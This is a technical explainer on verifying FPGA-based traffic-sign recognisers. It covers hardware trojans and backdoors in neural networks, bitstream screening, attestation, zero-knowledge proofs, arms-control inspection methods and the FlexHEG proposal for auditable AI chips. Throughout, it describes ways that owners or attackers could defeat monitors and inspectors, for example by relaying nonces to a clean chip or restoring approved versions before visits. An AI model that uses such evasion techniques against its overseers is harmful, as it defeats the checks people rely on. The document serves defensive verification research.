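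The easiest way to attack a sign recogniser is to alter the sign rather than the chip. Stickers or projected patterns can make the model miss a real sign or detect one that isn't there. No lock on the chip can prevent this, because the camera image is a legitimate input.

Fooling a product on the road is harder than fooling a model in a laboratory. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall success was much lower than earlier research suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they detect it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to fool the camera throughout the car's approach.

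This protection comes from the software around the recogniser, so a bare recogniser in an FPGA doesn't have it.

### Checking designs and bitstreams

Owners can check a design for trojans at several stages before they sign it. In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find trojans in the source code of a hardware design. It caught 92.30% of them, and 98.66% of its alarms were correct. It would be useful for checking a purchased block whose source is readable, but it missed about one trojan in 13.

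Cahill and colleagues check for changes made by the design software. They convert the finished bitstream back into a list of gates and use a mathematical tool to prove that it behaves the same as the source design. The method detected the malicious changes they inserted to test it, and it doesn't require knowing what a trojan looks like. It is hard to apply to a real recogniser, though, because design software optimises circuits heavily. Even a simple 32-bit counter failed the comparison because the software had removed one flip-flop. The researchers had to turn off some optimisations, and their full bitstream check worked on small Lattice chips.

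The comparison also has to be between the circuit and the trained model itself, rather than the hardware description. FINN-Tro adds its trojan while turning the model into code, before the hardware description exists, so a bitstream that matches the description perfectly would still contain the trojan.

Screening the bitstream directly is much quicker. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues, 2026) describes BLADEI, a detector that works without the source design or knowledge of the file format. It counts how often each byte value occurs in the file and runs a small neural network over a 4,096-byte sample. On a collection of 1,383 clean and trojaned bitstreams, it achieved an F1 score of 0.91, which combines the share of trojans caught with the share of alarms that are correct. It caught 127 of the 134 trojans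 in the test files. An earlier version, which Stahle-Smith (2025) described in *Real-time ML-based Defense Against Malicious Payload in Reconfigurable Embedded Systems*, scored 0.97, but on only 122 files.

BLADEI takes 16.4 seconds per file on a small board. Stahle-Smith and colleagues estimate that counting the bytes in FPGA logic would cut that step from 15 seconds to about 46 milliseconds.

The false alarms are a bigger problem than the speed. If the test set was a fifth of the collection and 91% of the verdicts were right, the detector raised about 18 false alarms on roughly 140 clean files. If one bitstream in 1,000 contained a trojan, an owner would have to investigate well over 100 clean files for each trojan found.

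It is also unclear whether BLADEI would find a trojan in a recogniser. The collection comes from 23 standard test designs, such as encryption circuits and small processors, and none of them is a neural network. Many files are variants of the same design with a different layout, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise those designs. The researchers leave deliberately disguised trojans for future work. Screening also has to happen before encryption, because encrypted bytes look random whatever the circuit does.

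### Testing blank chips

None of these checks would find a trojan that the factory built into the silicon. The owner of an FPGA can look for one by filling the chip with test circuits before loading the real design, which other chips don't allow. A common test circuit is the ring oscillator, a loop of logic that keeps switching between 0 and 1. Its frequency shows how fast the logic is in that part of the chip. Neighbouring parts normally have similar speeds, so one that differs from its neighbours suggests that something is wrong.

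Isaka, Shintani and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection*, applied this to finding second-hand Artix-7 chips that dishonest dealers might sell as new. Logic slows with age only where the old design used it. The method correctly separated recycled chips from 35 fresh ones without a chip known to be good. It detects ageing rather than trojans, but *Unsupervised Recycled FPGA Detection Using Symmetry Analysis* (2023) notes that a malicious addition can also upset the balance between matching paths.

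GrammaTech's *TFPGA* tool aims to find trojans and counterfeit or recycled chips by measuring a blank FPGA in detail and flagging anomalies. It needs no trusted reference chip. According to Inknowvation, which lists research awards, the project's first phase produced a prototype, and tests on trojan-infected chips were to follow in the second. Only such tests could establish how small a trojan the tool can find. Measurements of the programmable logic might also miss a trojan in the fixed security block.

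### Monitoring a recogniser in use

Bhunia, one of the researchers behind HAMLOCK, told Help Net Security that an effective defence would combine checks of the finished silicon with monitoring while the model runs. A monitor could track the network's internal values and flag abnormal ones. Warnecke and colleagues think this might help but would sacrifice much of the accelerator's speed advantage. Amgain and colleagues tested two simpler monitors, which check only inputs and outputs, on the model running with its malicious hardware. In most cases these did about as well as random guessing.

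Another option is to run the same images through a trusted copy of the rounded model on an ordinary computer and compare the answers. This would catch the FINN-Tro circuit soon after it became active. It wouldn't catch a backdoor in the weights, because the copy would make the same mistake.

Rechecking every image would make the FPGA pointless, so an owner would probably recheck a sample. Suppose the computer rechecks one image in 100, chosen at random, and a stop sign with a trigger is in view for two seconds at 30 images a second. The chance of rechecking at least one of those 60 images is about 45%, and the car may have passed the sign by the time the alarm goes off. Sampling is therefore better for detecting a trojan than for preventing its first use. It can't prove that a chip has no hidden functions, which is what an outside inspector would need to know.

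### When the model can't be replaced

An owner who finds a backdoor, or learns of a sticker that fools the model, usually has to correct the model or circuit. This takes time even on a chip that accepts updates, because the owner has to retrain the model or find the trojan, compile and sign the design again, deliver it to every device and block the faulty version.

An owner who has permanently locked the chip against reprogramming, or has used an antifuse chip, can't do any of this. The only repair is to replace the hardware, and until then every unit has a known fault that anyone with a printer may be able to exploit. Replacing recognisers on thousands of roadside poles could take months. A permanent lock does stop a thief from loading an altered model, but signature checks already provide most of that protection and still let the owner correct mistakes, so a permanent lock is usually a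 poor choice for a model that faces the public.

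## What a signed report from the chip can prove to an outsider

Suppose a city tells a safety inspector that every roadside pole runs version 12 of its sign recogniser, which the inspector has tested. Secure boot can't confirm this, because the city holds the signing key. But if a chip has a second key that the city doesn't know, it can use that key to sign a report of what it has loaded. Producing and checking such a report is called attestation.

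### From a random number to a signed report

Attestation takes five steps:

1. The inspector sends the chip a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip computes a hash of the bitstream it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash and the nonce together, using a private key that never leaves it.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the matching public key and makes sure the nonce is the one just sent.
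5. The inspector compares the hash with an expected value, the reference value.

The nonce prevents replay attacks, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains. Without it, the city could record one good report, load a different model and send the old report whenever the inspector asked.

The inspector also has to know that the public key belongs to a real chip and not to a laptop in the city's office. The manufacturer provides a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a chip it made. Often there is a chain of certificates, in which the manufacturer's root key signs a certificate for the chip's identity key, the identity key signs one for the firmware's key, and the firmware's key signs the report. The inspector can check the whole chain with the manufacturer's public key.

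Altera's chips support this. According to Intel, their security processor supplies the certificates and the signed hash, and an outside computer compares them with known values. The design software generates the reference value from the signed and encrypted bitstream (Intel, 2022), so the inspector could check the hash without being able to read the design.

Firmware computes the hash, so altered firmware could report a false one. Altera's Agilex 5 chips use a standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which addresses this problem by making the chip's keys depend on its code. Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT*, give the basic formula:

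CDI = Hash(UDS || Hash(code))

UDS is a secret unique to the chip, "code" is the first program on the chip that anyone can change, and || means joining two values end to end. The chip derives its keys from the result, the CDI, so changing one bit of the code changes the keys. The altered firmware can still report that the chip has loaded version 12, but it can't sign the report with the private key that matches the certificate. Each layer of software can derive the next layer's keys in the same way.

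### Four conditions

A correctly signed report is good evidence only if the key hasn't leaked, the manufacturer is honest, someone has examined the design from which the reference value was computed, and the report comes from the chip being checked.

If the city extracts the key from one chip, perhaps by one of the laboratory attacks described earlier, it can sign any report on an ordinary computer, and the inspector couldn't tell the difference. Sometimes an attacker can get a false key certified without extracting the real one. In August 2026, two security notices described flaws of this kind in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that signs similar reports in ordinary computers. According to AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata*, the first flaw could let an attacker obtain a certificate for a falsified attestation key. The second leaks information through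 the time the TPM takes to decrypt messages, which could also lead to falsified keys.

The flaws are in reference code that manufacturers share, and they also affect Intel's products, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026). An attacker needs privileged access to the TPM's commands, which most strangers lack but a computer's owner normally has. AMD released fixes to computer makers between May and August. Its list covers processors, not FPGAs, but an FPGA's attestation also depends on code that may contain mistakes.

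In some designs, the party under inspection has the signing key from the start. Papalamprou, Fotos and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Quantum and Blockchain-Based Attestation for Trusted FPGAs in B5G Networks*, built an attestation system for FPGAs in mobile networks and tested it with an AI accelerator on two AMD boards. A server checks the hash of the encrypted bitstream and releases the decryption key only if the hash is correct. Their best post-quantum version took about 2% longer than one with conventional signatures and key exchange. The system would stop a stranger from swapping the bitstream. Papalamprou and colleagues argue that it also protects against a malicious operator, but the company that runs the FPGA generates the signing key and supplies some of the reference values, so a dishonest company could presumably sign a false report.

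A dishonest manufacturer could certify a key that isn't in any chip, or keep copies of the chips' secrets. Many designs assume that this won't happen. *TNIC* (2025), which describes an attested FPGA network card, assumes that the manufacturer, the system designer and the supplier of the circuit all trust each other. Sisinni and colleagues reduce the risk by deriving the chip's secret from a physically unclonable function, so that even the manufacturer doesn't know it. This added less than 1% to their prototype's start-up time. In a method described by the Open Compute Project, a data-centre operator adds its own random bits to the chip and certifies the resulting key itself. This protects the operator if someone steals the factory secret, but it doesn't help an inspector who distrusts the operator. Neither method stops a manufacturer from building a chip that signs false hashes, a risk that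 arms-control inspectors have had to take seriously.

If the city supplies the reference value and nobody independent has examined the file, a match shows only that the chip loaded what the city said it would. An inspector who has read the source code still has to show that the bitstream was built from it, which is difficult because most design tools are closed, as Cahill and colleagues note. The inspector also needs to know what the hash covers. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* describes an attestation command for AMD's Alveo accelerator cards that retrieves measurements of firmware, which wouldn't identify a recogniser in the FPGA. A hash of the bitstream would miss weights in external memory.

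Finally, the city could keep one untampered chip in an office, forward every nonce to it and send back its replies. The signature, nonce and hash would all be correct. To prevent this, the inspector could record each chip's identity at installation and seal the chip into its pole, but then the result depends on the seal as well as the cryptography. Even then, the city could leave the untampered chip on the pole to respond to the inspector's nonces while a second chip beside it processes the camera's images.

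### Which file, and what the file does

Even if all four conditions hold, attestation only identifies the file the chip loaded. It provides no new information about how the model behaves. If the inspector missed a backdoor in version 12 last spring, every chip running that version will still correctly report version 12, and the report won't reveal the backdoor.

Attestation is still useful because it lets one careful examination apply to thousands of chips. Without it, the inspector would have to test the recogniser on every pole, and the city could swap it afterwards. But the report can't provide more assurance than the examination did. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs*, which describes software from the company Luna for examining finished bitstreams, makes a similar distinction. "Integrity" traditionally means checking the bitstream with a hash or checksum as it loads, and the paper proposes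 broadening the definition to cover the function the design is supposed to perform.

An inspector normally has to see a file to learn what it does, but the owner may refuse to show it because the model is a trade secret. Researchers have proposed several ways to solve this problem.

### A circuit that runs in step with the inspector

An outside device can check a chip without reading its configuration if the chip includes a small circuit whose output the device can predict. *Field Programmable Gate Array Bitstream Verification* (Hamlet, 2019), a patent for Sandia National Laboratories, describes a design in which each reconfigurable block of the FPGA contains a shift register that steps through a fixed sequence, and an outside unit runs identical registers.

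For example, a four-bit register might move every bit one place right at each step and fill the gap on the left with the XOR of the last two bits from before the move. Starting from 1001, it goes to 1100, then 0110, then 1011. If someone replaces the block after the second step and its new register starts from 1001 again, the chip will have 1100 when the outside unit expects 1011.

An attacker who knew the current state could start the new register in that state. To prevent this, the FPGA generates random numbers each time it starts and uses them to agree on a secret key with the outside unit. The two sides then set a secret starting state. At each check, the FPGA combines the states of its registers, encrypts the result and sends it to the outside unit, which raises an alarm if the value is wrong.

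This takes little data and doesn't interrupt the recogniser. It can also detect a change sooner than reading out the configuration, which the reader has to do one section at a time. If an attacker alters the first section just after the reader has passed it, the reader won't detect the change until it has read the rest of the chip and returned to that section. Hamlet's unit could detect the change at its next check.

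Hamlet argues that nobody can replace a block without detection, but he gives no test results. The circuit seems less suited to detecting small changes, since someone who rewrote a few lookup tables and left the register running might go undetected. Hamlet suggests adding direct readout for greater security. The circuit also can't show that the configuration was right to begin with, because a dishonest owner could put the registers beside any recogniser and they would stay synchronised.

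### Binding a scan to an encrypted bitstream

Cloud companies that rent out FPGAs have a problem much like the inspector's. They want to scan customers' bitstreams for malicious circuits, such as the power-hungry loops described earlier, but customers don't want to reveal their designs. Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues, in *A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment*, propose a protocol called DS+DLD, in which the customer's own computer does the scan. (The letters stand for DecryptStrapper and Dually Leveraged Deployment.)

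The cloud company sends the customer a sealed program that compiles the design, scans it and encrypts the bitstream, using the bitstream's hash as the key. The program then XORs this hash with a hash of the scan results and sends the resulting value to the company, which knows what scan results a clean design should give.

Suppose the hashes are four bits long, the clean results hash to 1010 and the bitstream hashes to 0110. The program sends 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. The company XORs this with the expected 1010 and gets 0110, the correct key. If the scan finds something and the results hash to 0011, the program sends 0101, and the company gets 1111, the wrong key. A root of trust on the FPGA tries to decrypt the bitstream, checks its hash and refuses to load it if the hash is wrong.

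The company never sees the unencrypted design, because the customer adds a second layer of encryption that only the FPGA's root of trust can remove. The customer can't fake a clean result by assuming every rule should pass, because the secret list includes rules that a harmless design should break.

The protocol depends on strong assumptions. The customer's computer and the FPGA both need a root of trust that resists side-channel attacks, and the rules have to recognise every malicious circuit that matters. Panoff and colleagues estimate that DS+DLD takes between a third and nearly all of the time that the most similar earlier protocol takes. They calculated this from the speeds of separate encryption and hashing operations, so their figures don't show how a complete system would perform.

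The result gives the company some information about the design's contents, which a plain hash would not. An inspector could perhaps use the same method with a different test, such as having the sealed program run thousands of sign photographs through the model and bind the model's accuracy to the bitstream. Panoff and colleagues don't consider this use. The owner would also physically possess the computer that runs the test, and so would have plenty of time to attack its root of trust.

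### Proving an answer without showing the weights

An inspector who doesn't trust the chip or its manufacturer can ask for a mathematical proof of each answer instead. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that doesn't reveal them and that the owner can't later match to different weights. For each image, the owner then provides the answer and a proof that the committed weights produce it. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the weights are secret but the architecture is public.

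Many of these systems rely on the sumcheck protocol, which lets the inspector check a long sum without adding it up. A network's layers consist mostly of sums of products, so they can be written in a form the protocol can check. For example, suppose the owner claims that h(x, y) = 3x + 2xy + 1 adds up to 12 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The owner adds up over y only and sends the result, 8x + 2. Its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 10, and the inspector checks that they add up to 12.
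2. The inspector picks a random x, say 5, where 8x + 2 is 42. The owner sends h(5, y) = 10y + 16, and the inspector checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 16 and 26, add up to 42.
3. The inspector picks a random y, say 7, where 10y + 16 is 86, and checks that h(5, 7) is 86.

An owner who claimed a total of 13 would have to send a false expression in the first step, such as 9x + 2. This equals the true expression only at x = 0, so at any other x the owner has to defend a wrong number in the next step, and the last check almost always exposes it. Real systems choose x and y from an enormous range. The method saves no work on four terms, but a sum of a million terms takes only about 20 rounds. In a real proof, the owner supplies the last value with evidence that it matches the commitment, and random masking keeps the weights hidden.

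Making a proof takes far more computation than checking one. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) puts the computation needed by general-purpose methods at 100,000 to 1,000,000 times that of the original calculation. Methods designed for neural networks are much faster. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the zkCNN system proved one answer from VGG-16, an image network with 15 million parameters, in 88.3 seconds, and the newer zkPyTorch took 2.2 seconds. Sanjaya and colleagues made zkCNN up to 3.25 times faster by proving groups of layers in parallel.

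Even at 2.2 seconds per proof, a camera that delivers 30 images a second would produce 66 images in the time needed to prove one answer. The city could instead record all its answers and prove a random sample that the inspector chose afterwards. A small sign recogniser should also be quicker to prove than VGG-16. Buying such a service may be difficult, though, because none of the four vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) examined sold these proofs as a product.

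A proof's large advantage over attestation is that it doesn't depend on a key inside the chip. If a trojan in the FPGA changes an answer, the owner can't prove that the committed model gave it. The proof has to reproduce the chip's rounding exactly. FPGA recognisers are well suited to this because they already use whole numbers, and most proof systems can't handle real-number arithmetic, as *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) points out.

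However, a proof of an answer contains no information about the chip. The owner would probably generate it on a server, which could run the committed model for the inspector while the chip on the pole runs another. The proof also can't show that the image came from the camera, or that the chip isn't secretly sending pictures elsewhere. And the committed model may have a backdoor, because a commitment, like a hash, only identifies the model.

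### Proving a property of a secret model

Zero-knowledge proofs can also prove properties of a model's behaviour. Zhong and colleagues built a system called PANDA that proves local robustness, meaning that a model gives the same answer for a chosen image and for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount.

There are too many such images to test one by one, so PANDA calculates limits that hold for all of them. Suppose that small changes to the image can move a hidden unit's sum anywhere between −1 and 3, and the unit outputs 0 for negative sums. Its output never rises above the straight line from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3. Replacing every unit with straight lines above and below it gives simple limits on the final scores. If "stop" beats every other class even in the worst case, no small change can alter the answer. The limits can be wider than the true range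 of scores, so a model may be robust at an image even when the method fails to prove it.

To save time, the owner finds suitable lines outside the proof and then proves only that they are valid. For a network with more than 2.9 million parameters, PANDA made a proof in 5 minutes, and checking it took 10 seconds. Such a proof is the most direct evidence about behaviour that an inspector can get without seeing the weights, but it covers only inputs close to one image. At 5 minutes each, proofs for all 12,630 test photographs in the German traffic-sign benchmark would take about 44 days.

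Those proofs wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because they cover only small changes to each pixel, and a yellow sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a large amount. The inspector would also need attestation to learn what the chip on the pole has loaded, and would have to examine the attested bitstream or get another proof to confirm that it contains the committed weights.

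## What arms-control laboratories learned about checking chips neither side trusts

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades on machines that one country controls and another must trust. An inspector can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. The country that owns the warhead, known as the host, therefore wants a machine called an information barrier, which keeps the measurement secret and displays only "pass" or "fail". According to *Hardware Security at the Limit*, a talk on nuclear verification, almost thirty years of research had produced several prototypes but no widely accepted system.

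A city that won't show an inspector its sign recogniser is in the same position as the host country in an arms-control inspection. The city fears that the inspection will reveal the model, and the inspector fears that the city has rigged the chip.

### Host and inspector

Arms-control laboratories call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication, which is unrelated to bitstream authentication. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that either check is fairly easy alone, but doing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to examine the machine in private. A host who goes last can rig it, and an inspector who goes last can add a hidden transmitter.

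Treaties have mostly avoided the problem by using very simple equipment. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the rules of New START, the US-Russian treaty that was then the only nuclear arms-control agreement in force. Inspectors had to send any equipment of their own 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it while the inspectors watched, and stored it between visits. The treaty allowed only basic neutron counters, mainly for confirming that certain objects were not nuclear. The inspectors themselves mostly checked that the counter responded to a test source, and barely examined its software.

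MacArthur and colleagues bar both sides from putting a "black box" into the machine, meaning any part that the other side doesn't fully understand. A commercial FPGA breaks this rule before anyone loads a circuit, because its security block is proprietary and the manual for it may be confidential. Its arithmetic circuits can also have undocumented functions. French, Schmidt and Dasu (2017), in *Initial approaches for discovery of undocumented functionality in FPGAs*, probed the multiplier block of a Xilinx Virtex-5 while it was running and worked out what it did in 1,136 undocumented modes. Such modes may be harmless leftovers from factory testing, but an inspector would have to establish that.

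Locking the recogniser makes inspection harder still. The encryption that stops a thief from reading the bitstream also stops the inspector, and neither can read the circuit out of a chip with read-back disabled. The city could give the inspector the AES key, but the inspector could then copy the model and, on chips that rely on a GCM tag alone, forge a new one.

The city could instead show the inspector the unencrypted bitstream in a closed room. To confirm that the encrypted file on the poles contains the same circuit, someone would then have to encrypt the examined file with the city's secret key and compare the two encrypted files. The inspector has to trust that the computer doing this won't swap the file, and the city has to trust that it won't leak the key. This is the original problem again, but one simple computer in a locked room is much easier to examine than a thousand chips on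 poles.

Encryption also gives neither side a way to check the silicon. *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?* (Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn, 2025) reviewed the published methods for finding hardware trojans and concluded that none is feasible for the people who buy and use FPGAs. Most methods require control over the chip's design or manufacture, a trusted reference, or a specialised laboratory.

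### Sandia and the Atomic Weapons Establishment

Sandia National Laboratories in the US and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) have jointly studied how to check chips that neither side trusts. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, a presentation by Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), compared custom chips, FPGAs and general-purpose processors for use in treaty equipment. It considered how much each costs and how much each can do beyond what the job requires.

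They also set out that the inspector needs to establish that the design does what the two sides agreed and nothing else, that no step between the design and the finished system adds anything, that the built system is equivalent to the design, and that nobody alters it during operation. Secure boot helps with the last requirement if the attacker is an outsider, but it doesn't help with the first.

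The laboratories' joint report, *FPGA Authentication Methods* (2017), concentrates on equipment that the host provides and the inspector must learn to trust. It suggests that its conclusions probably also apply when the inspector provides the equipment. Brotz's later paper, *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, counts equipment as host-provided if the host was the last to have sole control of it, even if it is an ordinary commercial product. By that definition, every FPGA on the city's poles is host-provided.

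In a student project at Sandia, described in *FPGA Authentication*, Hurd and Ott wanted to test an FPGA that processes signals from two neutron detectors. Using real detectors and a radioactive source would have been expensive and awkward, so they programmed a small hobbyist computer to imitate them. The computer simulated a source moving past the detectors, divided the simulated counts into 100-millisecond slices and sent them to the FPGA's input pins. Testers could also try unusual cases, such as a source moving sharply up or down.

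Huckelberry's imitation camera, described earlier, works in the same way, so an inspector could use one to test a recogniser. Such a test can reveal mistakes and crude rigging, but a chip with a hidden trigger would pass unless the tester happened to include that trigger in the test.

### Comparing each step with the one before

Since testing the finished machine isn't enough, Brotz proposes checking every step of its development. The two sides first agree on written requirements. They then check the first design against those requirements, and once they accept it, they use it as the trusted reference for checking the next step. They repeat this until they reach the machine in operation.

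If the inspector already has a trusted copy of a file, the comparison can be exact. The new file must match the copy bit for bit, and comparing hashes is enough to check this. The comparison has to be functional when no trusted copy exists or when the same design can legitimately take different forms, as when two compilers produce different files from the same source code. The inspector then has to work out what the new file does and confirm that it does everything in the reference and nothing more.

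Exact comparisons are nearly certain, while functional ones usually leave some doubt. Brotz notes that many of the tools for functional comparison don't exist yet or are still research projects. But once a functional comparison has succeeded, every later copy needs only an exact one, which attestation can provide on every pole.

For a recogniser, the chain might look like this:

| What the inspector checks | Trusted reference | Comparison | Main difficulty |
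|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Written requirements | Functional | Nobody can write complete requirements |
| Rounded model | Trained model | Exact, if the inspector repeats the rounding | The inspector has to see the weights |
| Hardware description | Rounded model | Functional | FINN-Tro adds its trojan at this step |
| Netlist | Hardware description | Functional | Design software rearranges the circuit |
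| Bitstream | Netlist | Functional | Many file formats are secret |
| Encrypted file in the chip | Bitstream | Exact | Someone has to use the secret key |

Brotz also proposes a way to measure how well a functional comparison works. Testers run it on unmodified builds to see how often it correctly finds a match, then on designs they have secretly changed to see how often it finds a difference. One organisation could build the equipment while another tries to detect any changes the first has made.

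A tool that does well in tests may still miss many changes. If it caught all 100 planted changes, the testers could be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than 3% of such changes. A real opponent would also look for the kinds of changes that the tool misses.

### Writing down what a recogniser should do

Brotz's method depends on requirements that are specific and complete, so that anything they don't mention is forbidden. This is realistic for a warhead monitor, whose job may be to light a green lamp if a measurement exceeds an agreed threshold. But engineers train a network to recognise stop signs because they can't write a rule that covers every stop sign in every light. Even an image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, too many for any document to list the right answer for each.

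The two sides could get around this by making the rounded model itself the agreed function. For every possible image, the circuit must give the same answer as the model. This requirement is complete, and whole-number arithmetic makes it exact. It also gives "nothing more" a clear meaning. The circuit may output only the class, and that answer may depend only on the current image, so a register that counts images is forbidden. FINN-Tro's counter and HAMLOCK's detector circuit would both violate the agreement, although the inspector would still need a good enough tool to find them.

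The weakness is the weights at the top of the chain, because any backdoor in them becomes part of the agreed function. The inspector also needs to see the weights, and the city may refuse.

A requirement on the recogniser's results lets the city keep the weights secret. The city might promise at least 95% accuracy on 3,000 photographs that the inspector took and never disclosed. A sample of that size measures accuracy to within about 0.8 percentage points, which is enough to show that the recogniser is competent. But the test provides almost no evidence about how the recogniser responds to a sticker that appears in none of the photographs.

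The two sides could also agree on how to make the model. The city would disclose the photographs, the training program and its random settings, and both sides would run the training and compare the resulting weights. The inspector could check the photographs for mislabeled stop signs. At ten seconds each, checking all 39,209 training photographs in the German benchmark would take about 109 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Rounding differences between computers can produce different weights, so both sides would need either the same hardware and software or a controlled order of calculation.

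For a traffic-sign recogniser trained on public photographs, this last approach seems best, together with a comparison between the circuit and the resulting model. The city loses little, because a competitor could train a similar model anyway. The owner of a face recogniser trained on private pictures would have much more to lose.

### Developing and compiling together

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that gives both sides confidence in the inspection machine. The two sides design it together and build several copies. The host certifies all of them, and then the inspector randomly picks one for the inspection and at least one more to take home and examine. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares, then test the chosen machine together and use it.

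Joint design had been only partly tried. A project called AVNG demonstrated some of it, but MacArthur and colleagues say that an associated project explored the issues and was not a true joint development. They also assume that both countries want the treaty to work, and that today's host will be the inspector on a later visit, which discourages cheating. A city and a safety inspector never swap roles, so the city has less reason not to cheat.

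For an FPGA, joint development would include joint compilation. Each side would compile the same source on its own computer, using the same software version and settings, and the two sides would compare the hashes of their bitstreams. This takes little computing time and would reveal a trojan added by the city's copy of the software. If both sides got the software from the same supplier, however, both copies might add the same trojan, and the hashes would match. If they used software from different suppliers, an exact comparison would not work, because the bitstreams would differ even without a trojan.

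Joint compilation also reveals the weights if the compiler builds them into the wiring. The city could avoid this by using a design that keeps the weights in memory. The two sides would compile the circuit with its memory blank, and the city would load the weights later. But the inspector would then have verified only the circuit, not the weights loaded into it.

### Picking chips at random

Random selection works because the host can't predict which copy the inspector will use. Suppose the host supplies ten copies, and the inspector picks one to use and one to take home. If the host rigs a single copy, that copy has only a 10% chance of being used. Rigging more copies raises that chance but also makes discovery more likely. The host does best by rigging five, which gives a 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%, chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home a clean one. If the inspector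 takes home three copies, the host's best chance falls to about 13%.

These odds assume that the inspector's laboratory always recognises a rigged copy. To find a malicious circuit in the silicon, the laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer and image it under a microscope. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues explain that this can show whether a chip is free of trojans, but that it takes too much time and money to use on a large scale. It also destroys the chip. A newer method reads the circuit's state with a laser, but the examiner has to remove the chip from its board and often open its package.

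The numbers are less favourable for a city with 1,000 poles. If 100 of them had rigged chips, the inspector would have to examine about 30, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten were rigged, the inspector would have to examine about 260. Probably few of these examinations would need to destroy the chip, since a city can alter a file or a circuit board far more easily than it can get AMD to make a rigged chip. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical details aren't well understood.

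### Seals, and testing without them

Someone has to make sure that nobody swaps or alters the machine between its selection and its use. Inspectors use seals and tamper-indicating enclosures for this, but the laboratories have little confidence in them. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with the resources of a state can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. A city is less capable than a state, but it has unsupervised access to its poles for months.

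Vavrek and colleagues therefore tested the machine for signs of tampering. The inspector runs it with a long, secret sequence of random settings before handing it over and records the results. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the two sets of results. The test covers the whole system, including libraries and firmware that a hash of the program would miss.

They tried this on a gamma-ray detector with a small radioactive source. In one attack, the host altered a software library so that the detector counted 10% of its readings twice during the hour of the inspection. A warhead with 10% of its radioactive material missing would then look complete. The host left the main program unchanged, so its hash would still match. But the settings that the inspector varied included the system clock, so the test could trigger the attack.

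Radioactive decay is random, so two honest runs never match exactly. Vavrek and colleagues compared the energy spectra (counts *p* and *p′* in each of *J* energy channels) using this measure:

χ²/ν = (1/J) · Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

A value near 1 means the two runs differ only by chance. If a channel records 100 counts in the first run and 110 in the second, its term is 10²/210, or about 0.5, which isn't suspicious. The same 10% increase from 10,000 to 11,000 gives 1,000²/21,000, or about 48, so longer measurements make small changes visible. The method detected both types of tampering tested.

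An FPGA recogniser with whole-number weights is easier to test this way because it should give exactly the same answer to the same image each time, so a single different answer is grounds for suspicion. The inspector should vary the clock, the image order and the length of the sequence as well as the images, in case a trojan depends on them. The inspector also has to run the test before the owner can undo any tampering. Treaty equipment goes straight back to the inspector after use, but a recogniser stays on its pole, so the city could restore the approved version before any announced visit.

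### Simpler chips

Brotz and Hymel (2016), in *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems*, report the conventional wisdom that more complex equipment is harder to authenticate. By that reasoning, a custom chip that can do only one job would be easier to authenticate than an FPGA, but designing and making one costs far more than buying an FPGA, and the owner couldn't update the model.

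Designers can also use fewer of an FPGA's features. The traffic-sign recogniser built with FINN used no multiplier blocks, so the undocumented modes of those blocks would matter less, as long as the inspector could confirm that nothing in the bitstream activated them. Its one-bit weights also kept the circuit small but made it somewhat less accurate. A city might reasonably accept lower accuracy in return for a circuit that an outsider can examine, if the surrounding software can combine answers from several frames. Even with a simple design, the chip would still contain its fixed security block.

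### FlexHEG: a chip that everyone can audit

Researchers who want to verify international agreements on AI now face the same problem. They mostly focus on data centres, where states might one day want to confirm that a rival isn't secretly training or running a dangerous model. Two current proposals differ on whether the two sides need a chip they can both trust.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a system that adds a "guarantee processor" to each AI accelerator to monitor what it computes and check it against agreed rules. The processor's design would be open source so that every party could look for backdoors, and it would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties approved them. A secure enclosure would protect it from physical attack. Revealing tampering is enough for verifying past use, but for promises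 about future use, the enclosure would also have to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker got through.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones. They wanted FlexHEG ready by 2027, so they also describe parts that owners could add to existing machines.

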